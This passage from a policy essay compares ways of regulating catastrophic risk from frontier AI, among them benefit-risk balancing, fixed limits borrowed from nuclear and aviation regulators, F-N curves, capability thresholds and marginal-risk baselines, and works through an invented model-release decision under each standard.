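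Jones built the simple model to show the main trade-off, and its assumptions limit what a regulator can take from it. The model assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth. If most of it went to a few people, the rest would have less reason to accept the risk. The model also holds the annual risk constant, so developers cannot lower it with safeguards or by waiting until they understand their models better. This leaves society only the choice to continue or stop, when in reality it could also continue more slowly and safely.

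Jones turned to safeguards in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If Americans value avoiding a death at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Under most of the assumptions he tries, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output each year (about $300 billion in the United States) to reduce the danger from AI, even for people who care nothing about future generations. Jones thus applies the safeguard test, which the FRONTIER Act's definition omits.

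### When the worst outcomes dominate

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman questioned whether benefits can be weighed against catastrophic risk. His argument applies to any danger with little data on extreme outcomes. Analysts don't know how widely outcomes vary, so they must allow for a much wider range than past data suggest. This produces a *fat tail*, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Each further loss also does more harm, because people have less left. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost anything to avoid the danger.

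A simpler example, which uses invented figures and counts only deaths, shows the practical difficulty. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event five times less likely. Events that kill 1,000 people contribute 10 expected deaths, those that kill 10,000 contribute 20, and the contribution keeps doubling with each tenfold increase. An event that kills a billion people has a probability of only about 1 in 1.6 million, but it contributes 640 expected deaths, more than all the smaller events together. If the true probability of that event is ten times higher, total expected deaths rise from 1,270 to 7,030, but no test of a model could distinguish between the two probabilities.

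William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how people value near-total ruin. Weitzman acknowledged that capping the possible loss makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on the cap. For AI, extinction roughly caps the loss, though analysts still have to decide whether to count future generations. Nordhaus's reply refutes the idea that society should make any sacrifice to avoid catastrophe, but it doesn't help a regulator whose answer depends on one probability that nobody can measure. Such a regulator can still weigh smaller harms against benefits, but needs another rule for the largest harms.

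One candidate is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, because people who follow it forgo large and likely gains to avoid remote dangers. He finds it attractive in a few circumstances, including when risks have fat tails and when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions. But he warns that a technology may offer a small chance of extraordinary benefits, or "miracles", which a regulator who looks only at the worst case would give up.

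Extreme benefits carry less weight than extreme losses because more wealth can make people only so much better off, while a catastrophe can take everything they have. If γ is 2 in Jones's model, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only about one-sixth more valuable than it is today, and would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Much longer lives are the main exception, so claims about medicine deserve the closest scrutiny.

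Maximin is most persuasive when following it means giving up little. A developer that protects its model files against theft removes one route to the worst outcomes and gives up almost none of the benefit of frontier AI. A permanent ban on frontier AI would sacrifice far more of that benefit, so Sunstein's reasoning supports it much less.

### Whose estimate and whose loss

Balancing benefits against risk also relies on estimates from the company that wants to sell the model, which knows the most about what the model can do and gains the most from a generous estimate of its benefits. If a developer claims that its model will bring forward a cancer treatment worth $2 trillion, that claim alone offsets 200,000 expected deaths at $10 million per life. The same company usually estimates the risk too, so it can both overstate the benefits and understate the risk.

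The FDA requires drug companies to support the benefits they claim with evidence, and an AI regulator could likewise give no credit for benefits without evidence from trials or earlier models. This rule would exclude some real benefits, since the most valuable uses of a new model may be ones nobody has tried. It is still reasonable when the danger is catastrophic, because a developer can gather the evidence through a limited release and then apply for a wider one.

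The hardest objection to the total test is that some harms cannot be compensated. Economists often defend the test by arguing that the winners gain enough that they could pay the losers and still come out ahead. But the dead cannot accept payment, and their families might not receive any. Valued at $10 million each, ten million deaths come to $100 trillion, which is close to a year's world output and far more than any developer or insurer could pay.

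The $10 million figure is misleading at this scale because analysts derive it from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay that workers accept for a slightly more dangerous job. If a worker accepts $100 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million, but this doesn't show that the worker would accept certain death for that amount.

Defenders of balancing can reply that patients who die waiting for a treatment get no compensation either. Governments also impose small risks on people without compensating them, for instance by allowing cars on the roads. They can justify this because they make thousands of such decisions, and almost everyone gains overall even if some people lose from a particular one. This justification works for many ordinary harms of AI, such as occasional bad medical advice, but not for extinction, because there would be no later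 decisions to make up for the loss.

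## Fixed limits and comparisons with existing risk

A risk limit applies however useful the activity is, unlike benefit-risk balancing. Aviation, nuclear and industrial regulators have used such limits for decades. Most of these limits came from a one-time comparison with risks that people already faced. Other rules, including the marginal risk tests now common in AI, repeat the comparison for every new product, so the baseline can change each time.

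### How regulators chose their numbers

Aircraft makers must show that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance for aircraft designers traces this limit to accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to have no more than one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowed rate equally among them to get one in a billion for each.

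An AI regulator could copy the method more easily than the number. Suppose it allowed a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe from all frontier AI together, and counted ten developers, each with models that could cause a catastrophe in ten ways. Each of the 100 routes would then be allowed an annual chance of one in a million. Starting from the total keeps many small risks from adding up to a large one. But every developer's share would shrink when another entered the market, and the existing developers would resist that.

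Besides setting a numerical limit on risk, aviation regulators forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. For AI, the equivalent might be a rule that a system may not rely on a single filter to keep users from getting instructions for a weapon. Inspectors could check compliance without estimating any probability.

Britain's limits on individual risk go back to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which compared nuclear risks with others that society bears in return for benefits. HSE set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, about the level in the most dangerous occupations. For members of the public, it set the limit at 1 in 10,000 per year, roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time. It considered an annual risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

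A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people one event could kill, as with the two imaginary plants described earlier. If frontier AI carried just under a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be within the British limit for the public, but the expected toll would be almost 800,000 deaths a year.

In 2001 HSE proposed a separate limit for large accidents. The risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 per year. HSE took the number from Canvey Island on the Thames, where it had studied the danger to people living beside large oil and gas installations. It used the level of risk that society had been prepared to tolerate there as a guide for other sites. The American definitions of AI catastrophe start at a similar number of casualties but don't include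 a probability.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets two levels for the yearly chance of an accident at a site that kills 100 or more people, an upper level of 1 in 100,000 and a lower level of 1 in 10 million. Most of the deaths would probably be cancers from very low doses across a very large population, so ONR counts them over 100 years, but only within the UK. An AI regulator that counted only domestic deaths would leave out most of the victims of a worldwide epidemic. ONR also uses the death toll as a stand-in for other damage, such as the cost of cleaning up contaminated land.

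A draft revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps both levels but plays down their authority. It says the risk framework has "no legal status" and is meant to show inspectors where to concentrate. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) accordingly renames the "numerical targets" as "risk indicators". Companies had been using them as targets. For example, the designers of the UK EPR reactor adopted the regulator's numbers as their "Safety Design Objectives", according to EDF Energy. ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its announcement *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

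Nuclear operators comply with a number that has no legal force because they need a licence to run a reactor, and ONR can shut down a site that exceeds the upper level. AI developers need no such licence in most countries, so they could ignore an advisory number.

In the draft, ONR accepts periods of heightened risk if operators justify them, but operators cannot rely only on the period being short or average the risk over a longer one. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who keep extending the period. The same rule would matter for AI developers because they replace models every few months. A developer could not justify a model with a 1 in 1,000 annual risk by arguing that it adds only about 1 in 12,000 if it stays in service for a month.

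Past tolerance is weak evidence that a risk is acceptable. The residents of Canvey Island may not have known how large their risk was, or may have been unable to move. The aviation figure reflects what engineers had achieved rather than what passengers had agreed to. Koessler and colleagues report that participants in talks at the 2025 AI Action Summit acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements and that numerical thresholds can hide this. Still, a limit based on an old comparison has the advantage that a company cannot change it to suit its next product.

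### Plotting frequency against deaths

HSE and ONR each set a limit for one size of accident, but such a limit doesn't specify how much rarer a larger accident must be. Engineers address this with a *frequency-number curve*, or F-N curve, which plots the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, F, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. A plant's curve slopes downwards because accidents that kill at least 1,000 people are a subset of those that kill at least 100. The regulator draws a straight limit line on the same chart, and the plant passes if its whole curve stays below the line.

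The limit line has the form

F = C / Nᵃ

where C sets its height and a its steepness. Engineers call this a slope of −a. If a is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people may then contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000, so the regulator treats a death in a large accident like a death in a small one. If a is 2, an accident ten times as large must be 100 times rarer, and each larger class may contribute only a tenth of the expected deaths of the class below it. Such a regulator is averse to large accidents and will demand more spending to prevent 1,000 deaths together than 1,000 deaths one at a time.

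Dutch authorities long used a guideline for industrial sites that started at 1 in 100,000 per year for ten or more deaths and had a slope of −2. HSE and ONR published single points, so the table below extends those points with a slope of −1.

| Highest annual frequency | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more | 10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| From HSE's point, slope −1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
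| From ONR's upper level, slope −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Dutch guideline, slope −2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million billion |

At 1,000 deaths, the strictest of these lines is 10,000 times lower than the most lenient, and Koessler and colleagues also found that existing limits for accidents of that size vary widely. A government that wants to borrow a limit for AI therefore has to choose among them. The last column shows the result of extending a line far beyond the accidents it was meant for. Nobody could demonstrate a probability of one in 100 million billion, and officials chose the Dutch slope with chemical plants in mind.

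People disagree about whether aversion to large accidents is justified. Critics point out that a death matters as much to the victim's family whether or not others die the same day. But a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and leave a town unable to recover. This argument has modest force for a chemical plant that might kill 100 people instead of ten, and much more for a catastrophe that could destroy the institutions people would need to rebuild.

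An AI regulator should check a model against the limit at every death toll, because AI risk may fall more slowly than the limit as the death toll rises. Suppose a model's annual chance of causing 100 or more deaths is one in a million, ten times below ONR's upper level, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only five times rarer. The permitted frequency falls tenfold at each step, so the margin halves each time. The model still passes at 100,000 deaths but fails at a million, so a regulator who checked only the limit for 100 deaths would approve it.

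### Proposals for AI

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. They found that in all four, government agencies define how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they comply. AI developers mostly do both themselves. Behrens and Özcan add that other industries often got their limits only after a disaster. For instance, the United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

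Their account of American reactors is also useful for AI. Operators must keep the chance of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million. Core damage can lead to a release but need not harm anyone outside the plant, and engineers can estimate its probability more easily than that of a release. An AI regulator could likewise limit the probability of precursors to a catastrophe, such as the theft of a model's weights. Because the reactor limit applies to each reactor, a fleet of about 95 that only just complied would suffer core damage about once a century, and a fleet twice as large would suffer it twice as often. A limit for each AI model would likewise allow the total risk to grow with the number of models.

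A capability threshold is also a limit on a precursor, and Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving it from a risk limit. In an invented example, a regulator allows a model a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing an outbreak that kills 1,000 or more people. Analysts expect 50 people a year to seek the model's help with such an attack, and safeguards stop 99 in 100 of them, so on average one person gets help every two years. To stay within the limit, the model may raise each helped attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 5,000.

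If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and all 50 attackers get help, so the permitted increase falls to 1 in 500,000. Analysts then look for the level of ability that would produce each increase, perhaps by measuring how many laboratory steps novices complete with the model's help. This gives two capability thresholds, with a far lower one for published weights. The thresholds are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, however. If 500 people sought help instead of 50, both permitted increases would fall to a tenth of their size.

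Experts support setting a limit on risk more than they support a strict rule to enforce it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in late 2024 and scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents favoured setting a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and applying closer scrutiny to any system that exceeds a limit (1.49). A strict rule against releasing such a system scored 0.00, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. But a limit that only triggers closer scrutiny is not really a limit, since the developer can still proceed after the review.

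Respondents mildly supported basing AI limits on those in other industries (0.61), but agreed somewhat more that those limits may not apply to AI (0.82). Support for deriving capability thresholds from risk limits averaged 0.70 among respondents outside the private sector and −0.08 among those within it. Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may overstate support for thresholds.

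*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter position, treating intolerable risks as absolute and holding that no benefit could excuse a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. It recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to mass unemployment, most of them stated in words. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. For some other risks, the paper outlines numerical thresholds but leaves the percentages as x, y and z for others to fill in.

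The threshold therefore depends heavily on the word "substantially", which Raman and colleagues define only as more than detectable. They have good reason not to set it lower, because if any measurable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have an incentive to run tests too crude to find one. But two honest evaluators could still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold, which is the kind of dispute a fixed limit should prevent.

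Raman and colleagues give more precise advice on safety margins. For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also describe two ways to compare an uncertain test result with a limit. Suppose the limit is a rise of five percentage points in novices' success rate, and a trial finds a rise of four, with a plausible range from one to seven. The model passes if the evaluator uses the average, but fails if the evaluator uses the upper end of the range. They would treat the range's overlap with the limit as a reason to run a larger trial.

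ONR, by contrast, wants operators to compare their best estimate with its levels, because those levels are based on real industrial data and a deliberately pessimistic estimate would not be comparable. Limits on AI risk are not based on such data, so evaluators have better reason to use the upper end of their estimates.

Other proposals don't use probability. In 2024, scientists from China and the West proposed *red lines*, abilities that no AI system should have regardless of its safeguards, such as copying itself without human approval. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes closed-door talks on how diplomacy could establish red lines that governments could measure and enforce. Red lines are easier to negotiate than numerical limits, but they share the main weakness of capability thresholds.

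### Comparing a new system with an old one

The French railway rule known as GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Engineers can therefore approve a system without setting a number for acceptable risk. A driverless metro may have more accidents at the doors if fewer collisions make up for them. Each improvement can also become the standard for the next line, so safety should only rise over time.

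The rule suits railways because engineers have long accident records for the old system and a new train usually replaces an old one. If the two are equally safe and carry the same passengers, total risk stays the same. AI developers often release a new model alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. Even when a developer retires its previous model, the new one may have more users and more permissions. Also, nobody has a record of catastrophes from earlier models to use as a baseline.

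AI developers more often use *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. If a model only repeats what a terrorist could read in any university library, withholding it prevents almost no harm. Researchers measure how much difference a model makes through "uplift" studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The result depends on which other resources the group without the model may use.

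| Baseline | What the new model answers for | How the baseline moves |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and textbooks | Everything it adds to ordinary research | Slowly, as AI-written material spreads online |
| Other companies' current models | Only what goes beyond its rivals | Up with each more dangerous release |
| The developer's previous model | Only the latest improvement | Up with each of its own releases |
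| The world at a fixed date | Everything added since then | Not at all, but it becomes harder to reconstruct |

Suppose novices complete 10% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with the internet alone, 28% with the best available model, and 30% with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the internet alone and two over the best available model. Both figures are correct, but a developer free to choose the baseline would report the two-point increase.

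### How total risk can climb while every model passes

Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. For example, suppose that frontier AI carries a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and that a regulator approves any model that raises the current total by no more than 10%. Five developers each release four models a year, and each model adds the full 10%. After one year, the risk is almost seven times as high. After three years and 60 releases, it is about 300 times as high, or roughly 3% a year, even though every developer has followed the rule and no release looked much worse than the one before.

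The growth is exponential because each allowance is a percentage of a rising total. If the regulator instead let each model add a fixed 1 in 100,000, the same 60 releases would raise the risk to 7 in 10,000, which is far better, but the total would still have no ceiling. A tougher test for each model would not set one by itself, because the total also depends on how many models pass.

Developers can reasonably reply that refusing a new model prevents little harm and sacrifices its benefits if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives would-be attackers a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe. A second model with the same abilities barely changes that chance, because an attacker needs only one of them. Some developers' frameworks let them consider competitors' models for similar reasons.

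The reply is strongest where attackers can easily switch from one model to the other. It fails for accidents and loss of control, because each model is then a separate source of danger. Withholding one of ten equally risky models would remove about a tenth of the total risk. The reply is also weaker when the rival's model runs only on the rival's own servers, because the rival may have better safeguards and can withdraw the model later.

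Even for misuse, companies can use the argument to excuse one another. Two developers with equally dangerous unreleased models could each say that the other will release soon, so its own model would add no risk. Both would pass the marginal test, and the public would bear the full risk, which the developers could have prevented by both waiting. One company acting alone may be unable to prevent this, but a regulator with authority over both can stop both releases. It cannot stop a foreign developer, so the argument still has some force when the rival is in another country. A regulator could reasonably accept the argument only for comparisons with models that are already public and that nobody can recall, since a rival's expected release may never happen.

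The moving baseline is more of a problem than comparison itself. German railway engineers have used a baseline that no company can raise. They start from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 per year among older children, and allow a new technical system to add no more than about a twentieth of that. An AI regulator could similarly compare every model with the level of risk at a fixed date and limit the total increase. Marginal risk would still be useful for showing how much of that allowance each model used.

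A ceiling on total risk becomes hard to apply once existing models have used it up. If the regulator then refused every new model, it would block some that add no danger, including some that would help defenders repair software or detect outbreaks. ONR has a comparable problem with old nuclear sites whose risk is above its upper level. When it lets one keep running, it looks for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could admit new models that add no measurable risk and require developers to restrict the hosted models that contribute most. It could do nothing about weights that are already public, so it would have to apply the ceiling most strictly before developers publish new ones.

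## One release decision judged by each standard

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would bring $20 billion of benefits a year (all figures here are invented). With no extra safeguards, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people. The developer could add Safeguard A, a monitoring system that costs $50 million a year. It could then also add Safeguard B, about five more weeks of testing and repair before each yearly release. That delay costs a tenth of the year's benefits, or $2 billion. Each expected death counts as a loss of $10 million.

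| | No extra safeguards | With A | With A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Benefits per year | $20 billion | $20 billion | $18 billion |

### Judging the model on agreed figures

Under a standard that weighs total benefits against total harm, the developer can release the model as it is, because the benefits are 200 times the expected harm. The model would pass even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were just under 1 in 5. At 1 in 5, the 2,000 expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, would equal the $20 billion in benefits.

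An ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each safeguard is stricter. Safeguard A prevents eight expected deaths a year at a cost of $6.25 million each, which is below the $10 million value assigned to preventing a death, so the developer must add it. Safeguard B prevents another 1.5 expected deaths a year at about $1.3 billion each, so the developer may leave it out.

ALARP's cost test with a disproportion factor of 10 gives the same answer, because A costs less than its benefit and B costs about 133 times its benefit. But the developer could change the answer by presenting A and B as one package. Together they cost $2.05 billion and prevent deaths valued at $95 million. That ratio of about 22 exceeds the factor of 10, so the developer would not have to adopt either safeguard. An inspector should therefore test each safeguard separately.

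Whether B is compulsory also depends on whose losses count. When HSE compares possible regulations, it includes losses to consumers, such as reduced choice, so the full $2 billion would count against B. If only the developer's own lost profit counts, B becomes compulsory once that loss is below $150 million, which is ten times the value of preventing the deaths B would prevent. The loss would be below that level for a developer that keeps less than 7.5% of its model's benefits as profit.

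AFAP without economics requires both safeguards, because both are feasible, and then permits release unless still more testing would lower the risk again.

The 2017 device regulation requires A, which lowers the risk without reducing the benefits. Whether it requires B depends on what "benefit-risk ratio" means. If the phrase is taken literally, the regulation requires B, because B raises the ratio of benefits to expected harm from 1,000 to 3,600. If it means benefits minus expected harm, the regulation does not require B, which lowers that figure from $19.98 billion to just under $18 billion.

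Medical researchers have reasons to prefer subtraction to ratios. *A proposal for using benefit-risk methods* describes a measure called *net clinical benefit*, which is expected benefit minus expected harm. *Comparing multiple competing interventions in the absence of randomized trials* adds that when two treatments have nearly the same benefit, the margin of error around the ratio can become too wide to be useful. These arguments don't establish what European legislators meant, but they make the literal reading a poor guide to B.

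Only a fixed limit rules out release. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 per year. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for 10,000 deaths is 200 times lower, or 1 in a million per year. Even with both safeguards, the model's risk is 50 times that limit. To meet it, the developer would need about three more safeguards as effective as B, each cutting the remaining risk to a quarter.

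Extending the limit this way has some official precedent. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed the same proportional slope. But HSE also warned that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. That warning applies even more strongly to an AI model, which has less in common with a chemical plant than a dam does.

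The refusal does not depend much on the choice of limit. Koessler and colleagues report limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, including a British one of 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss one of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Even if these limits were made only proportionally stricter for 10,000 deaths, that is, ten times lower, the risk from the model with both safeguards would be five times the British limit and 500,000 times the Swiss one. To approve the model, a regulator who started from HSE's 50-death limit would have to allow an accident with ten times as many deaths to be more than half as likely. A death in a large accident would then count for much less than a death in a small one, which is hard to defend.

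By contrast, the model would easily meet a limit on individual risk. If everyone in the world is equally likely to be a victim, ten expected deaths a year give each person a risk of about 1 in 800 million, far below the 1 in a million that HSE considers broadly acceptable. The distinction between individual and societal risk affected enforcement. Under HSE's guidance, since withdrawn, inspectors were not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and companies were expected to adopt measures of low or reasonable cost voluntarily. A government that wanted a risk limit to stop this model would have to apply the limit to societal risk and instruct inspectors to enforce it.

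The marginal-risk standard permits release without either safeguard if a rival already offers an equally risky model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts such comparisons but cautions that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm a downloadable model may cause later.

If five companies release such models and each adds a separate danger, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 1 in 200. If the only danger is the same few attackers using whichever model they can get, the chance stays near 1 in 1,000. In the second case, a court might struggle to blame any of the five companies. Koessler and colleagues suggest borrowing the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model, and each company could answer that the attackers would have used another one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025)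 concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. If that level were the extended British limit, the first of the five models would already have failed.

| Standard | Safeguards the developer must add | May the developer release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing total benefits and harms | None | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis of each safeguard | A | Yes, with A |
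| ALARP's cost test, factor of 10 | A | Yes, with A |
| AFAP without economics | A and B | Yes, with both |
| 2017 device wording, literal ratio | A and B | Yes, with both |
| 2017 device wording, net benefit | A | Yes, with A |
| British limit extended to 10,000 deaths | More than A and B | No |
| Marginal risk, with an equally risky rival | None | Yes |

### Changing the value of a death

HSE expects companies to vary the assumptions behind a cost-benefit analysis, especially when they use it to argue against a safeguard. One obvious assumption to vary is the value of preventing a death, which the US Department of Transportation now sets at $14.2 million. At that value, A is an even better bargain and B still costs about 94 times its benefit, so no verdict in the table changes.

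Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and ALARP, which otherwise give the same results, differ on A if a lower value is placed on preventing a death. HSE's withdrawn guidance gave £1.65 million in 2008 prices, about $3 million at the exchange rate of the time. At that value, A's benefit would be about $24 million, less than half its cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the developer leave A out, but ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would still require it. The factor thus protects the public when officials set a low value on preventing a death. It doesn't change the result for B, which ALARP would require only if that value were more than about $133 million.

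### Adding a small chance of extinction

The case so far has one possible catastrophe of a known size. Suppose the model also has a very small chance of killing all eight billion people alive, a loss of $80,000 trillion at $10 million each. Suppose too that B cuts this chance by three-quarters, as it does for the smaller catastrophe. Several verdicts then change, at the following levels of risk for a model that already has safeguard A:

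| Yearly chance of extinction | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 800 billion | The model exceeds the extended British limit because of this risk alone |
| 1 in 320 million | ALARP's cost test requires B |
| 1 in 30 million | Cost-benefit analysis of each safeguard requires B |
| 1 in 4 million | Balancing the totals forbids release without B |

At 1 in 4 million, extinction accounts for 2,000 expected deaths a year and the smaller catastrophe for two. The decision then depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. Two analysts who put it at 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million would reach opposite conclusions about releasing the model with A alone. Adding B would help somewhat, since balancing the totals would then permit release at any probability of extinction up to about 1 in 1.1 million.

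Even these low levels may matter, because many researchers think the danger from AI as a whole is far greater. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over 100 models a year for a century, each model would carry a risk of about 1 in 200,000, which is 20 times the level at which balancing the totals forbids release without B.

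The extinction risk that balancing allows also rises with the claimed benefits. If the developer claimed $2 trillion a year instead of $20 billion, the model could carry an extinction risk of almost 1 in 40,000 and still pass. But even enormous benefits do not justify every risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. In its baseline case, society should accept the technology only if the one-off chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. If the danger instead continues and grows with people's consumption, society should never develop the technology.

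None of the figures in the table counts future generations, and the case for B does not require counting them, because a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction is enough to make B worth $2 billion to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on giving great weight to the distant future.

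### Disagreements about values and about facts

In the original case, everyone accepts the same probabilities, costs and benefits, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement over whether to require B or whether to release the model at all. HSE's account of the criteria regulators use helps to explain why the disagreement persists. *Equity-based* criteria start from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and they usually lead to a fixed limit. *Utility-based* criteria compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. *Technology-based* criteria require the best available controls whatever the circumstances.

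Requiring B under AFAP is close to applying a technology-based criterion. HSE objects that such criteria often ignore the balance of costs and benefits, as in making furniture factories install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. Requiring B is similar if extinction is left out. If society could buy safety elsewhere at A's price, $2 billion would prevent 320 deaths instead of 1.5.

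Someone who refuses release under the limit holds that the public is entitled to a level of protection that $20 billion of benefits to other people do not override. HSE thinks some risks are unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. A supporter of balancing can reply that the limit came from a chemical complex with much smaller benefits. Koessler and colleagues accept part of that reply, because they want regulators to consider benefits when setting a limit. International shipping regulators did something similar when they used aviation's safety record and revenues to judge how much benefit would outweigh a death. For this model to pass, a regulator who did the same for AI would have to conclude that the benefits justified a limit 50 times looser than the extended British one.

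People with different values should be able to agree on Safeguard A. It costs $50 million, prevents harm worth $80 million, and takes nothing away from users. Only the developer has a reason to object, because it pays for the safeguard while other people receive the protection. The marginal risk standard and balancing the totals both let the developer leave A out, so they settle that conflict of interest in the developer's favour.

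The two readings of the 2017 wording differ instead because they give a phrase different meanings, and legislators could end that dispute by replacing "ratio" with "balance".

Other disagreements are about facts, so a new finding could change a verdict without changing anyone's values. Whether five similar models are five times as dangerous as one depends on how attackers behave and how models fail. If B turned out to cost $10 million a year, both cost tests would require it. If the developer found safeguards that cut the risk below 1 in a million, even the extended limit would allow release.

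The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse when extinction is a possible outcome. A person who opposes release may believe that no benefit could justify the risk, or may be willing to weigh the risk against the benefits but think a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction is too high. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still object if the chance were 1 in a billion, since only the first person would.

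Outsiders can't easily put that question to a developer, because developers rarely publish the figures behind their decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that describes severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would include the 10,000 deaths in this case. The framework scored 0% for stating a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because it attached no probability to any specific risk. A critic who thinks that developer's model is too dangerous therefore can't tell whether the developer estimates a lower risk than the critic does or is willing to accept a higher one.

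## Whether the remaining risk can be estimated

A developer that publishes no probability of catastrophe may be withholding one, or may never have worked one out. How much the missing probability matters depends on the standard, because some standards require a probability, others require only a comparison between two options, and a few require no estimate.

| Standard | What the person applying it must know |
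|---|---|
| Fixed limit | How likely a catastrophe of each size is |
| Balancing total benefits and harms | How likely and how large each important benefit and harm is |
| ALARP's cost test | How much a safeguard lowers the probability |
| Marginal risk | How much the model adds to the baseline |
| AFAP without economics | Whether a safeguard lowers the risk at all |
| "At least as safe as the old system" | Which of two systems is safer |
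| Good practice, or a ban on single points of failure | Whether the developer has complied |
| Capability threshold | Whether the model has reached the stated ability |

Rules about good practice and capability still depend on a judgement of risk, which the people who write the rules make in advance. If they judge badly, a developer can comply fully and still be dangerous.

A standard that needs a probability can also work with a poor estimate if the estimated risk is far from the point where the decision would change. In the hypothetical release decision described earlier, the model with both safeguards had a risk 50 times the extended British limit, so the estimate would have to be 50 times too high before refusing release was a mistake. ALARP with a factor of 10 would require Safeguard A unless the estimate was more than 16 times too high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is more sensitive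 to error, because it would stop requiring A if the true risk were 40% lower than estimated. It therefore matters whether estimates of AI risk are accurate to within a factor of two, ten or a thousand.

### What testing can show

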